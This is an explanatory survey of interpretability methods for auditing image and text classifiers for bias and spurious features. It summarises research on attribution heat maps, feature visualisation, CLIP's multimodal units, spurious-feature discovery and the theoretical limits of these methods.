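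They conclude that auditors can't interpret such plots without considering how the data arose, and they question the use of any explanation method that relies only on inputs and outputs. Their examples don't support such a broad conclusion, because they studied only partial dependence plots and close variants and left SHAP and LIME to future work. In the lending example, Shapley values did identify postcode once the auditor compared them between groups.

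### Heat maps and the horse classifier

When the input is an image, each pixel gets a score, and the scores are shown as a heat map. The simplest heat map shows the gradient, which is how much the output would change if a pixel became very slightly brighter. Integrated Gradients averages each pixel's gradient along a path from a baseline, often a black image, to the real image, then multiplies that average by the difference between the pixel's real and baseline values. Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards from the output, dividing each neuron's share among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions, until the whole output has been distributed among the pixels. These methods need white-box access.

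*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) applied layer-wise relevance propagation to two classifiers, a neural network and an older type of model, trained on a standard set of 9,963 photographs. Both were good at recognising horses. The neural network's heat maps highlighted the horse and rider, but the older model's highlighted the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source. Nobody had noticed that the tags appeared mainly on pictures of horses.

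The researchers then tested whether the model depended on the tag. Removing it from horse pictures greatly weakened the older model's prediction but barely affected the neural network's. Adding it to a picture of a Ferrari changed the older model's prediction from "car" to "horse". These edits are counterfactual tests and provide stronger evidence than the heat maps, which were useful because they showed the researchers what to edit.

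People can't inspect thousands of heat maps, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed a way to sort them, called spectral relevance analysis. The software makes a heat map for every image in a class, shrinks the maps to the same size, and groups similar ones into clusters. The clustering also produces a set of numbers called eigenvalues, and large jumps between them indicate how many distinct clusters there are. A person then looks at each cluster. The older model's heat maps for horses fell into four clusters, which focused on horses with riders, tags in upright pictures, tags in wide pictures, and hurdles and other riding equipment.

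Sorting the heat maps also revealed a fault in the neural network. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the edges of the others. The padding in pictures of aeroplanes was usually plain blue, like the sky, and the network had learned to use it. When the researchers changed the padding, the network's output changed a lot. They had missed this fault when they inspected heat maps by hand for all 20 classes.

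Heat-map clustering can therefore find spurious features that slice discovery misses because they lead the model to correct answers.

Clustering heat maps works best when the spurious feature is always in the same place. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a network that detects skin cancer in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*. They had added a dark circle around the edge of pictures of melanoma, like the view through a microscope. Other images had rulers, which doctors place beside suspicious moles. The method found the circles but not the rulers, because rulers can appear anywhere in the picture.

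Pahde and colleagues then clustered scores from inside the network. Layer-wise relevance propagation gives every channel a score on its way back to the pixels, and they kept each channel's highest score, wherever it occurred in the image. Images with rulers now formed a cluster. The researchers warn that a specialist has to judge an unusual cluster, because it may reflect sound medical reasoning that the model rarely needs. If a spurious feature dominates a class, however, relying on it is the model's normal behaviour and may not stand out. In their tests, this sometimes happened with a fake timestamp on images of the gut.

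### Race in medical scans

Heat maps show which parts of an image influenced a model's output, so they are of little help when the relevant information is spread across the whole image. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021) found that neural networks can recognise a patient's self-reported race from medical scans, which radiologists can't do. (The 2022 journal version lists Judy Gichoya first.) The measure was how often a network gave a random Black patient a higher score for being Black than a random patient of another race, so guessing would give 50%. The networks scored 95% to 99% on chest X-rays, and 96% to 98% when tested on chest X-rays from a different source. They scored 91% on X-rays of hands and 84% on mammograms.

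The researchers ruled out several simple explanations for how the networks recognised race. Predicting race from body mass index alone scored at most 55%, and predicting it from patients' recorded diseases scored at most 61%. Removing bone density information from the X-rays left the networks' score at 94% or more. The networks could still recognise race from different parts of the body and from coarse or fine detail alone. After making heat maps and covering parts of the X-rays, the researchers concluded that the features the networks had learned appeared to involve every region of the image, so a heat map could not isolate one area as the source.

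A model can learn information about race without being trained to predict it. The researchers froze a network trained to detect disease and trained only a new final layer to predict race from the network's existing activations. It scored 86%. The network therefore contained information about race, but this doesn't show that it used that information to diagnose anyone. Banerjee and colleagues argue that the danger is that a radiologist looking at the same scans would not be able to tell if a model misclassified every Black patient. An outcome audit that used patients' recorded race could find such a pattern even if nobody ever learned which pixels caused it.

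### Do attributions track bias?

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, measured how closely attributions match bias in models that detect hate speech. They took online comments that mentioned a race, gender or religion, replaced the words for one group with words for another, and recorded how much the model's confidence in its original answer changed. They then correlated this change with the attribution score for the original group words. A high correlation means that comments where words like "Black" or "white" have large scores tend to be the ones where swapping the group changes the model's confidence most.

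The table shows the average correlations for race. The researchers trained BERT, an older language model, for the task, but only prompted Qwen3-4B, a small chatbot model.

| Method | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, ignoring direction | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Gradient, overall size | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Gradient, average | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Integrated Gradients, average | 0.45 | 0.04 |
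| Shapley values (KernelSHAP) | 0.21 | 0.02 |

Occlusion hides each word in turn and records how the output changes. Attention uses the weights with which the model combines information from different words. Both gradient rows start from the word's gradient, which is a list of numbers because the word enters the model as one. One row averages the list, so positive and negative entries cancel. The other measures the list's overall size, which avoids this and raises the correlation on BERT from 0.06 to 0.50.

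Wang and colleagues conclude that the best methods are effective for detecting biased predictions. That is reasonable for BERT but generous for Qwen3-4B, where the best correlation in the table is 0.32. Occlusion also has an advantage because hiding a word is very similar to swapping it. An auditor who already has a list of words to check could swap them and measure the bias directly. Attribution would be more valuable for finding words nobody had thought to check, but this study supplied the words to check.

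The researchers also tried using attributions to choose the least biased of several models, ranking them by the average attribution score on group words in a small sample of comments. No attribution method consistently did as well as swapping the group words in the same sample. For Qwen3-4B and similar models, swapping ranked the candidates in exactly the right order.

Attributions were more useful in training. Wang and colleagues used several attribution methods to penalise BERT for giving high scores to group words. With Integrated Gradients, the gap in false negative rates between comments about Black and white people fell from 8.9 points to 2.1, while accuracy fell only from 79.0% to 78.0%. The average effect of swapping race also fell, from 3.6 points to 2.9. But the gap in false positive rates rose from 1.0 points to 3.3, even in the version the researchers had selected for good accuracy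 and a small gap in false positives.

In a small trial, human annotators looked at explanations for 48 predictions and rated how much each prediction relied on racial bias. Their ratings correlated with the measured bias at 0.43 when they saw occlusion scores without direction, and at 0.25 when they saw Shapley values. The correlation was only 0.12 for the method they found easiest to interpret. A clear explanation may therefore persuade people without helping them spot bias.

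Asking the model whether bias had influenced its answers worked less well. Qwen3-4B answered yes for only 86 of its 4,000 answers about race, and swapping the racial group had less effect on those 86 than on the rest.

### Sanity checks and an impossibility theorem

A heat map can look convincing without depending on what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and checked whether the heat maps changed. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. Plain gradient maps changed, as they should. Maps from the popular method Guided Backpropagation hardly changed even after the researchers randomised the upper layers. Such a map mostly traces the edges in the picture, so it can't show which of them the model relies on. Passing these checks is a minimum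 requirement, since a map may depend on the model and still mislead.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved a more general limit that applies to complete and linear attribution methods, including Shapley values and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over some baseline data. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate effects of each input, an input's score depends only on its own effect.

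These properties make an attribution score depend on how the model treats cases far from the one in question. Suppose an applicant to the lending model has exactly the average income. Her Shapley value for income is 0.6 × 0 = 0, although income has the largest weight in the formula and a small raise would improve her lending score. A model that ignored income would also give a Shapley value of 0, so an auditor can't tell the two models apart from that value alone.

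With a formula this simple, the auditor could avoid the problem by looking at another applicant. The theorem shows that for flexible models such as neural networks, the problem can arise for any applicant. For any two ways a model's output might respond to a slight change in an input, such as rising and falling, someone could build one model that responds each way and adjust both elsewhere until the input gets the same score. A test that uses only the score therefore can't be guaranteed to do better than guessing. Its guaranteed true positive rate is never higher than its worst false positive rate.

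The theorem concerns the worst case, and models trained on real data might behave better. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range, measured how the output changed, and checked whether the attribution scores could predict the change. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better than guessing on tables, but no method did on images.

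The theorem and the experiments count against treating a low attribution score as proof that a model ignores an input, but they don't rule out every use of attribution in an audit. They concern small changes to inputs that can take many values, so they don't directly cover replacing one recorded race with another. They also don't contradict the horse example, where the researchers used heat maps to form a suspicion and then tested it by editing the pictures.

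Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model repeatedly instead. In one example, a watermark covers ten pixels, and the model's output can't change faster than its inputs. About 20,000 queries would be enough to catch, with no false alarms, over 90% of models whose output changes by more than 1% when those pixels change by 5%. The number of queries needed grows very quickly with the number of inputs, so the auditor needs some idea of which inputs to test.

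### When explanations disagree or favour one group

Two attribution methods can give different answers even when both work as intended. Suppose a model multiplies one input by the square of another, both inputs are 1, and the baseline for both is 0. The output is 1, but it would be 0 if either input were at its baseline, so the Shapley values are 1/2 each. Integrated Gradients gives 1/3 to the first input and 2/3 to the second, because the output is more sensitive to the second all along the path from the baseline to the actual inputs. If the second input were a proxy for race, two auditors could report different shares of the credit for it without either making an error. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a similar published case where it is unclear which method is right. An auditor who tries several methods could report only the answer she prefers, so it is better to choose the method in advance.

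Explanations can also be less accurate for some groups. Popoola and Sheppard argue that simplified explanations tend to fit minorities worse because there are fewer similar cases to learn from. Suppose an auditor fits a simple rule to a lender's decisions on 900 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. The rule matches 95% of decisions for group A but only 60% for group B. It matches 91.5% of decisions overall, but it can't explain the 40% of group B decisions that it fails to reproduce. Reporting the match rate separately for each group would reveal this problem.

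Popoola and Sheppard also consider it bias if a model approves two applicants who differ only in race but the explanations for the approvals differ, for example if debt counts more heavily against one and income counts more heavily in favour of the other. Such a difference is worth investigating because it could decide who gets the loan when applicants are closer to the cut-off. But the explanation method may also have produced it, so the auditor should vary debt and income for both applicants and check whether the model's decisions diverge.

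## Feature visualisation: images of what a network has learned to detect

Feature attribution can only explain a network's response to an existing input, so if none of an auditor's X-rays has a hospital tag, no heat map will highlight one. Feature visualisation creates an input instead. The auditor picks a unit (a single neuron or channel in the network), and a computer generates an image that activates it as strongly as possible. The idea comes from neuroscience. As Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) explain in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, one way to study a brain cell is to find its "preferred stimuli", the inputs that make it fire most.

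### Activation maximisation

The computer starts from random noise or a plain grey image and runs it through the network. It then calculates the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to each pixel, changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats the whole process hundreds or thousands of times. The network's weights don't change. The auditor needs white-box access because both the activation and its gradient come from inside the network.

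*Feature visualization for convolutional neural network models trained on neuroimaging data* (2022) gives the objective in a simple form. The computer looks for the image x that maximises

f(x) − λ × R(x)

where f(x) is the unit's activation, R(x) is a penalty for looking unnatural, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. To visualise a whole class, f(x) can be the class's logit, the raw score behind its probability. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, got better images from logits than from probabilities, possibly because the easiest way to raise a class's probability is often to make the other classes less likely.

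Without the penalty, the result is usually a noisy pattern that activates the unit strongly but looks like nothing in particular. These patterns seem to be closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered, often imperceptibly, to fool a network. Olah and colleagues don't fully understand why the noise appears, but think it comes partly from the way networks shrink an image between layers.

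A small example shows the effect of a penalty. Suppose a unit's only inputs are two neighbouring pixels, a and b, with brightness from 0 to 1, and its activation is 3a − b. The gradient is 3 for a and −1 for b, so the computer brightens a and darkens b until a is white and b is black, a sharp edge with an activation of 3. If we subtract a penalty of twice the difference in brightness, the edge scores 3 − 2 = 1, but two white pixels score 2 − 0 = 2, so the computer produces a plain white patch. In a real network, penalising differences between neighbouring pixels removes much of the noise, but it also discourages genuine edges.

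Another remedy is to randomly shift, rotate or resize the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. A stronger remedy is to allow only images that a separate image generator can produce. Olah and colleagues say this gives the most realistic pictures, but that it may be unclear which details come from the network under study and which from the generator.

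Researchers usually show real photographs that activate the unit next to the optimised image, because each can correct a misreading of the other. If every photograph that strongly activates a unit shows a hummingbird at a feeder, the photographs can't reveal whether the unit responds to the bird or the feeder. An optimised image might, because it only has to include what activates the unit. But optimisation normally produces only one extreme example. One of Olah and colleagues' images had eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. When they optimised several images to differ from each other, some had no eyes, and fur seemed a better description. Real photographs supported this, including one of a spoon with a texture and colour like dog fur.

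### Activation atlases

A network can have thousands of units, which work in combination. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), Carter, Armstrong and colleagues therefore mapped the combinations that a network commonly produces. They ran a million photographs through an image classifier and recorded the activations at one random patch of each as a list of numbers. A standard algorithm then arranged the lists on a flat map, with similar ones close together. They laid a grid over the map, averaged the activations in each square, and used feature visualisation to make an image for each average. They also labelled each square with the class that its average activations most supported.

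Skin colour was much the same throughout the part of the atlas that showed people, and the researchers suspected that this reflected the training photographs. This is a reason to check the classifier on people with other skin colours, but it doesn't show that the classifier does worse on them. One square that supported "great white shark" looked like both a shark's mouth and the red stitching on a baseball, so the researchers pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale. The classifier's answer changed to "great white shark". They tried ten such patches on 1,000 photographs each, and the answer changed to the intended class about two times in five. An atlas can show only activations that occur in the photographs used to make it, and averaging within a square may hide rare ones.

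### Three units in CLIP

The best-known examples of bias found this way come from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images paired with text. CLIP turns images and text into embeddings, which are similar when the image and text match. A user can therefore write any list of categories, and CLIP will pick the one whose embedding is closest to the image's. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined the units in one version of CLIP using optimised images and the real images that activated each unit most.

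According to OpenAI's summary, most units were easy to interpret. Many responded to an idea in several forms. For example, a "Spider-Man" unit responded to the comic-book character, pictures of spiders, and the written word "spider". The researchers also found a "Middle East" unit associated with terrorism, an "immigration" unit that responded to Latin America, and a unit that responded to both dark-skinned people and gorillas.

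These units show that CLIP learned associations that could harm people if they affected its answers, but not how often they do. CLIP's answer depends on many units together, and some may distinguish between things that another unit responds to alike. Olah and colleagues found a unit in an earlier network that responded to cat faces, fox faces and cars, but this doesn't mean that the network couldn't tell a cat from a car. The CLIP unit that fires for both dark-skinned people and gorillas is a much more serious reason to look for errors, but an auditor still has to test whether CLIP makes them.

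One way to test a unit's influence is to activate it and see whether the network's answer changes. The researchers did this with a "finance" unit, which responded to piggy banks and to a row of dollar signs. When they activated it, CLIP classified an image of a dog as a piggy bank. OpenAI's summary reports no such test for the three units linked to groups of people.

Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating CLIP*, tested the model's behaviour directly by having it classify 10,000 photographs of faces into 21 categories. Fourteen categories combined a race with a sex, four were "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan", and three were "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". The table shows how often CLIP chose one of the last seven.

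| Race in the dataset | Non-human category | Crime-related category |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 14.4% | 16.4% |
| White | 5.5% | 24.9% |
| Indian | 7.6% | 24.4% |
| Latino | 3.7% | 10.8% |
| Middle Eastern | 2.0% | 19.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| East Asian | 0.0% | 1.3% |

The non-human column shows the kind of error one might fear from the unit that fired for dark-skinned people and gorillas. The crime-related column is harder to predict from the units. White and Indian faces ranked highest there, whereas the "Middle East" unit alone might have suggested that Middle Eastern faces would. The test isn't a perfect match for that unit, since none of the categories mentioned terrorism. It also used a different version of CLIP from the one Goh and colleagues studied, so it can't confirm that any particular unit caused the errors.

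Agarwal and colleagues then added the category "child", and the share of people aged 10 to 19 whom CLIP put in a non-human or crime-related category fell from 29.5% to 14.7%. CLIP processes an image separately from the list of categories, so the new category would not have changed the activation of any unit that responds to the image. An auditor can't tell from the units alone how often CLIP will make an offensive mistake, because this also depends on the categories that the user writes.

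In *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024), Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues applied activation maximisation to CLIP as a whole. They started from noise and changed the image until its embedding was as close as possible to that of a phrase. They made 100 images for "A successful student in university", and another version of CLIP labelled 98% of them as men. When the phrase specified the student's sex, over 99% of the labels agreed with it. Most images for "nurse" were labelled as women, and most for "mechanic" as men.

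The 98% figure shows the direction of the bias but exaggerates its size. Suppose the best picture of a male student has a similarity of 0.31 to the phrase and the best picture of a female student has 0.30. A program that always maximises the score will draw a man nearly every time, despite the small difference. Kazemi and colleagues warn that such biases may not appear when people use CLIP normally.

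A later experiment in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) changed the activations themselves, using a technique that splits CLIP's embeddings into separate concepts. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the embeddings to label celebrities as male or female, then strengthened one concept at a time in an embedding and recorded the classifier's prediction. Strengthening "bearded" shifted the prediction towards male, "blonde" towards female, and "glasses" slightly towards male. A beard is reasonable evidence for this task, but glasses are close to a spurious feature.

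### From images to a tested list of spurious features

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, used visualisation in a procedure that ends with a test of the model's behaviour. They applied it to ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, to look for "harmful" spurious features. These features can make a classifier choose a class even when the photograph contains nothing from that class.

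They first chose a classifier trained to resist adversarial changes, because maximising activations in such a network produces recognisable shapes instead of the noise an ordinary network would produce.

Neuhaus and colleagues then split the evidence for each class into components. The last layer before the output has 2,048 neurons. Each neuron's contribution to a class is its activation multiplied by its weight for that class, and the contributions plus a constant add up to the class's logit. Principal component analysis then finds the combinations of these contributions that vary most across the class's training photographs. One combination might be high for the hummingbird photographs that include a feeder and low for the rest.

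With two neurons, the calculation is short enough to do by hand. Suppose their average contributions for a class are 2 and 1, and a particular photograph gives 5 and 5. The photograph is above average by 3 and 4, which adds 7 to the logit. Let the first component combine the neurons in the proportions (0.6, 0.8) and the second in the proportions (0.8, −0.6). The photograph's value on the first is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, and on the second 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 4 = 0. To convert these values back into logit, multiply each by the sum of its component's proportions:

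first component: (0.6 + 0.8) × 5 = 7
second component: (0.8 − 0.6) × 0 = 0

The first component therefore accounts for all the extra evidence in this photograph. If it detects feeders, the photograph scored above average because of the feeder.

The researchers then made an image for each of the 128 components that varied most. They started each image from grey, so anything visible in the result came from the optimisation. They limited the total change to the image to keep the optimisation from pushing activations to unrealistic levels. For each class, they kept the ten components whose images the classifier most confidently assigned to that class.

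A machine learning researcher reviewed these ten components for every class. For each component, the researcher saw the optimised image, the five training photographs with the highest values for that component, and heat maps showing where the component responded. The researcher marked a component as spurious if the optimised image mainly showed something other than the class, the five photographs consistently contained the same thing, and the heat maps mostly fell outside the class object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total, and produced 337 candidates. After a second person checked them, 322 spurious features in 230 classes remained.

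For several classes, the researchers then searched nine million other photographs for ones with high values on the suspect component. They kept those that the original classifier and three ordinary ones all assigned to the class even though the class object was absent. All four classified bird feeders without birds as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars, and eucalyptus plants as koalas. Some of the feeders had bees on them, but the classifiers still labelled them "hummingbird", even though "bee" is also an ImageNet class. Only about 15% of the hummingbird training photographs showed a fully visible feeder.

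These photographs show that a feature can be enough for a classifier to predict a class when the object itself is absent. They don't show how often this happens, because the researchers kept only photographs that fooled the classifiers. For each class, they checked the 625 top-ranked photographs, and between 77 and 179 met all the conditions. Many of those for hummingbirds showed red flowers, and the researchers had to search Flickr for more pictures of feeders.

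Neuhaus and colleagues also made a test set for comparing other classifiers, with 75 photographs for each of 100 spurious features. The score is the chance that a classifier assigns the class a higher probability for a photograph that shows it than for one with only the spurious feature. A classifier that ignored the feature should score 1. The classifier used to find the features scored 0.63, and a much more accurate one trained on the same 1,000 classes scored 0.88. Among classifiers first trained on a larger version of ImageNet, with about 21,000 classes, and then fine-tuned, the best scored 0.92. The larger version has classes for some of the spurious features, including bird feeders. The original classifier's score is probably too low, because it was one of four classifiers used to select the photographs, and each photograph had to fool at least two of them.

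Finally, the researchers changed the classifier so that spurious components could no longer add to a class's logit. The original classifier's score rose from 0.63 to 0.76, while its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell only from 57.4% to 56.8%. This supports the labellers' judgement that these components helped the classifier give wrong answers. The score is still well below 1, so the components don't account for all of the classifier's reliance on the features.

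### Spuriosity rankings

In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Moayeri, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested for the opposite failure, where the object is present but the usual spurious feature is missing. People examined the five most important neurons for each ImageNet class, using photographs, heat maps, and versions of the photographs altered to activate the neuron more. They marked 630 class–neuron pairs in 357 classes as spurious. This list is longer than Neuhaus and colleagues' partly because a feature didn't have to trigger the class by itself to count. However, Neuhaus and colleagues report that examining single neurons missed the bird feeder, because the top neurons for hummingbirds all responded to similar photographs.

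The researchers then gave each photograph a "spuriosity" score:

spuriosity = average of (activation − class mean) / class standard deviation

The score is an average over all the neurons marked as spurious for that class. Sorting the otter photographs by this score puts otters in water at one end and otters on land at the other. The auditor can then compare a classifier's accuracy at the two ends without collecting new photographs.

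Moayeri and colleagues did this for 89 classifiers, using the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked photographs in each class. All the classifiers were less accurate, by 10% to 30%, when the spurious features were absent. The classes with large gaps in accuracy tended to be the same across classifiers (average correlation 0.69). They conclude that the training data matters much more than the training method. If they are right, an auditor can find features in a network that is easy to visualise and then test for them in another, as Neuhaus and colleagues also did.

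An average gap can hide classes where the effect is reversed. In about 16% of the classes, classifiers did worse when the spurious feature was present. For example, accuracy on photographs of car wheels was 54% lower when the spurious feature, the car's body, was prominent, because the body is also evidence for whole-car classes.

The method can also suggest biases involving race. Moayeri and colleagues used the CelebA photographs of celebrities to examine neurons that contributed to a classifier's decision between blond and brown hair. Some responded to faces instead of hair. The photographs that activated such a neuron most seemed to show people of a different race from those that activated it least. The researchers predict that a classifier may fail on blond people with brown skin. An outcome audit could test this by comparing error rates by skin colour among blond people.

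### DEXTER: from images to a written report

These procedures need a collection of photographs and many hours of a person's time. DEXTER, the method by Carnemolla and colleagues that generates its own images, needs neither. It searches for words instead of pixels. The language model BERT fills in one or more blanks after a phrase such as "a picture of a". The image generator Stable Diffusion then draws what the completed phrase describes, and the classifier under audit scores the picture for the chosen class.

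BERT would normally choose the most likely words, so DEXTER steers it by putting a list of adjustable numbers in front of the sentence. BERT's weights stay fixed. The gradient of the classifier's score passes back through the image generator and BERT to these numbers, which change slightly at each step. The gradient was often too weak by itself, so DEXTER also records which words have scored best on average and adjusts the same numbers to make BERT more likely to choose those words. For the class "patio", one search passed through "tree", "house" and "courtyard" before it settled on "patio". A search takes about ten minutes per class.

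Carnemolla and colleagues tried it on Waterbirds, in which most birds appear against a matching background. They ran the search four times for each class, excluding words it had already found. The words for land birds were "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard", and the words for waterbirds were "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor". All eight describe places rather than birds. For blond hair in CelebA, where few of the blond people are men, the words were "woman", "person", "head" and "girl".

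The researchers then used the words to sort the training photographs into groups, such as waterbirds on land, and retrained the classifier to do well on the group it handled worst. The table compares this method with ordinary training and with the same retraining using the correct group labels.

| | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
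| Ordinary training | 47.7% | 94.9% | 62.6% | 97.3% |
| Groups from DEXTER's words | 91.3% | 91.7% | 90.5% | 92.0% |
| Correct group labels | 90.0% | 93.3% | 89.9% | 91.5% |

Four words per class were therefore about as useful as a label on every photograph. Retraining still requires photographs, although the search does not. Both datasets have one strong spurious feature that is easy to name, so the results don't show how well the search would work with a weaker or more unusual one.

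DEXTER generates 50 images that the classifier assigns to the chosen class. GPT-4o mini describes each image, then uses the descriptions to write a report that includes whether the class is biased. The researchers tested this with two classifiers that classified faces as aged 20 to 29 or 50 to 59. They trained one on equal numbers of men and women in each age group, and the other on data with too many men in the younger group and too many women in the older one. The photographs came from a dataset they call FairFaces.

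The reports on the second classifier correctly mentioned too many men in the younger class and too many women in the older one. The reports on the balanced classifier said neither class was biased by sex. However, the report on the younger class of the biased classifier described the focus on men as "slight" and listed it after biases in skin tone and facial features, which the researchers had not planted. An auditor who didn't know about the planted bias might have investigated skin tone first.

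The extra findings may reflect real biases in the classifier, or Stable Diffusion may tend to draw young people in a certain way whatever the classifier responds to. The instructions for describing the images may also be a cause, because they asked for the ethnicity and age of every person. Comparing the reports on the two classifiers is more informative than reading either alone, since both depended on the same image generator and instructions.

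A hundred people rated how well the reports identified the presence or absence of gender bias, giving an average of 4.0 out of 5. But the researchers had told the raters beforehand which classifier was biased. The ratings therefore measure whether a report agreed with the known answer, not whether it would have led someone to that answer.

A better check used 30 ImageNet classes. For each class, the researchers took the most important visual detail from DEXTER's report, added it to a plain request for a picture of the class, and generated 100 images. Adding the detail raised the average share of images that the classifier assigned to the class from 65% to 81%. The share rose for 20 classes, stayed the same for seven, and fell for three. The largest fall was 17 points, for "rifle", where the added detail was people in dark clothing.

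## How far a feature visualisation can be trusted

Neuhaus and colleagues used real photographs of bird feeders to confirm what a visualisation had suggested. Other researchers have tested how much an auditor could learn from a visualisation alone.

### The processing-path check

If a visualisation explains how a network recognises cats, the network should process it in much the same way as a photograph of a cat. Units that respond to fur and paws, for example, should respond to both. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested this on Inception-V1, an image classifier that researchers often use to study feature visualisation. They chose ten classes at random and made ten visualisations of each class's output unit. They used output units because each is trained to respond to a known class.

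At each layer, the researchers compared the activations from a visualisation with those from a photograph of the same class, using a rank correlation, which is high when the same parts of the layer are most active for both images. They then rescaled the result so that 1 is the usual similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the usual similarity between photographs of different classes. Suppose the correlation is 0.30 between two cat photographs and 0.20 between a cat photograph and an aeroplane photograph. If the correlation between a cat visualisation and a cat photograph is 0.21, the visualisation scores 0.1.

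The visualisations scored close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of the network. In those layers, a visualisation of a cat resembled a photograph of a cat about as little as a photograph of a pizza did. The scores rose only in the last third. Low scores in the earliest layers might not matter, because a visualisation can have unusual colours and edges and still show the right object. But Geirhos and colleagues argue that a useful visualisation should match real photographs by the middle and upper layers, which respond to more complex features such as parts of objects.

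Unfamiliar subjects can't explain the low scores. The researchers tested this explanation with photographs of things that belong to none of the network's classes. Except in the last few layers, the network processed two photographs of the same unfamiliar thing more similarly than a visualisation and a photograph of the same familiar class. However, visualisations may be much more unfamiliar to the network than any photograph.

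Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisations do not explain how networks process natural images, which is a broad conclusion to draw from one network and one way of making the images. Images from a classifier trained to resist adversarial changes, like the one Neuhaus and colleagues used, might do better on the check. A low score also doesn't prove that the object in the picture is irrelevant. A network could process a real feeder and a synthetic one through different internal paths and still classify both as hummingbirds. An auditor would need photographs of feeders to test this.

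A high score also does not prove that a visualisation is a good guide to bias. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass, in a network trained on photographs where cows always appear on grass. If the visualisation is a realistic cow on grass, it will pass the check, and the auditor will probably conclude that the unit detects cows.

### What the extremes leave open

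Even a perfect visualisation shows only where a unit's activation peaks. Researchers sometimes make a second image that lowers the activation as far as possible, but the two extremes give little information about what happens between them. For example, on the interval from 0 to 1, the functions x and x¹⁰ both have a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1, but at x = 0.8 the first is 0.8 and the second is about 0.11.

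Geirhos and colleagues proved a general version of this. Suppose an auditor knows exactly which images give a unit its highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are. If she guesses the midpoint of the two activations for any other image, her error will never exceed half the range. No other way of using this information can guarantee a smaller error, even if she also knows that the unit belongs to a neural network or that its activation never falls as the inputs rise.

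The proof constructs two functions that have the same minimum and maximum values at the same two inputs. Halfway between those inputs, one function is still at its minimum and the other is already at its maximum, so any single guess must be wrong by at least half the range for one of them. The auditor can't even be sure which extreme a new image's activation will be closer to.

More knowledge about the function helps, but the auditor may need a lot of it. If the function is a straight line with one input, the two extremes determine it completely. With two inputs they may not. Suppose a unit in an X-ray model responds to a hospital tag and to immature bone, each measured from 0 to 1, in one of these ways:

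mostly tag: 0.9 × tag + 0.1 × bone
mostly bone: 0.1 × tag + 0.9 × bone

Activation in both versions is highest when the tag and the bone are fully present and lowest when neither is, so the most activating image is the same for both. But an adult's X-ray with a tag gives an activation of 0.9 in the first version and 0.1 in the second, so the fault is serious in the first and minor in the second.

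The penalties that researchers add to make the images look natural can sometimes help here. With a penalty of 0.2 for each element, the best image for the first version contains only the tag, and the best image for the second contains only the bone. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a penalty could make predictions reliable for functions as simple as these. But for a real network, the auditor would not know whether something was missing from the image because the unit does not respond to it or because the penalty removed it.

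### From the worst case to trained networks

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show how often visualisations mislead people about networks in actual use. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are simple functions, which a network could easily learn. Their proof even covers networks that fit their training data as well as possible, but for this they chose data with inputs spread evenly over every possible value. Real photographs are a tiny and highly structured part of all possible images, and training on them might rarely produce functions like the counterexamples. The researchers leave this as an open problem.

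The researchers did test whether people find units easier to understand when the units behave more linearly, as the theorem suggests they should. For 84 units in Inception-V1, they optimised an image and measured how sharply its path turned from one step to the next. Units with smaller turns at the start were easier for people to interpret (rank correlation −0.36). But the researchers found no relationship between ease of interpretation and how far the whole path strayed from a straight line. They call the evidence preliminary.

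A method that is right about most units could be useful to an auditor even if a theorem proves that it must fail on some possible ones. Experiments can measure how often people using the method are right.

### Can people predict what a unit will do?

Olah and colleagues claimed in 2017 that optimisation "isolates the causes of behavior from mere correlations". If so, someone who has seen a unit's visualisations should be able to predict how covering part of a photograph changes the unit's activation. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people could do this for units from nine layers of Inception-V1.

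For each unit, the researchers took a photograph that activated it strongly and made two copies, one with a square patch placed where it reduced the activation most and the other with the patch placed where it reduced the activation least. Participants saw nine reference images for the unit and had to choose the copy that still activated it more. Guessing would be right half the time. Fifty online workers saw each type of reference image, and another 50 saw none.

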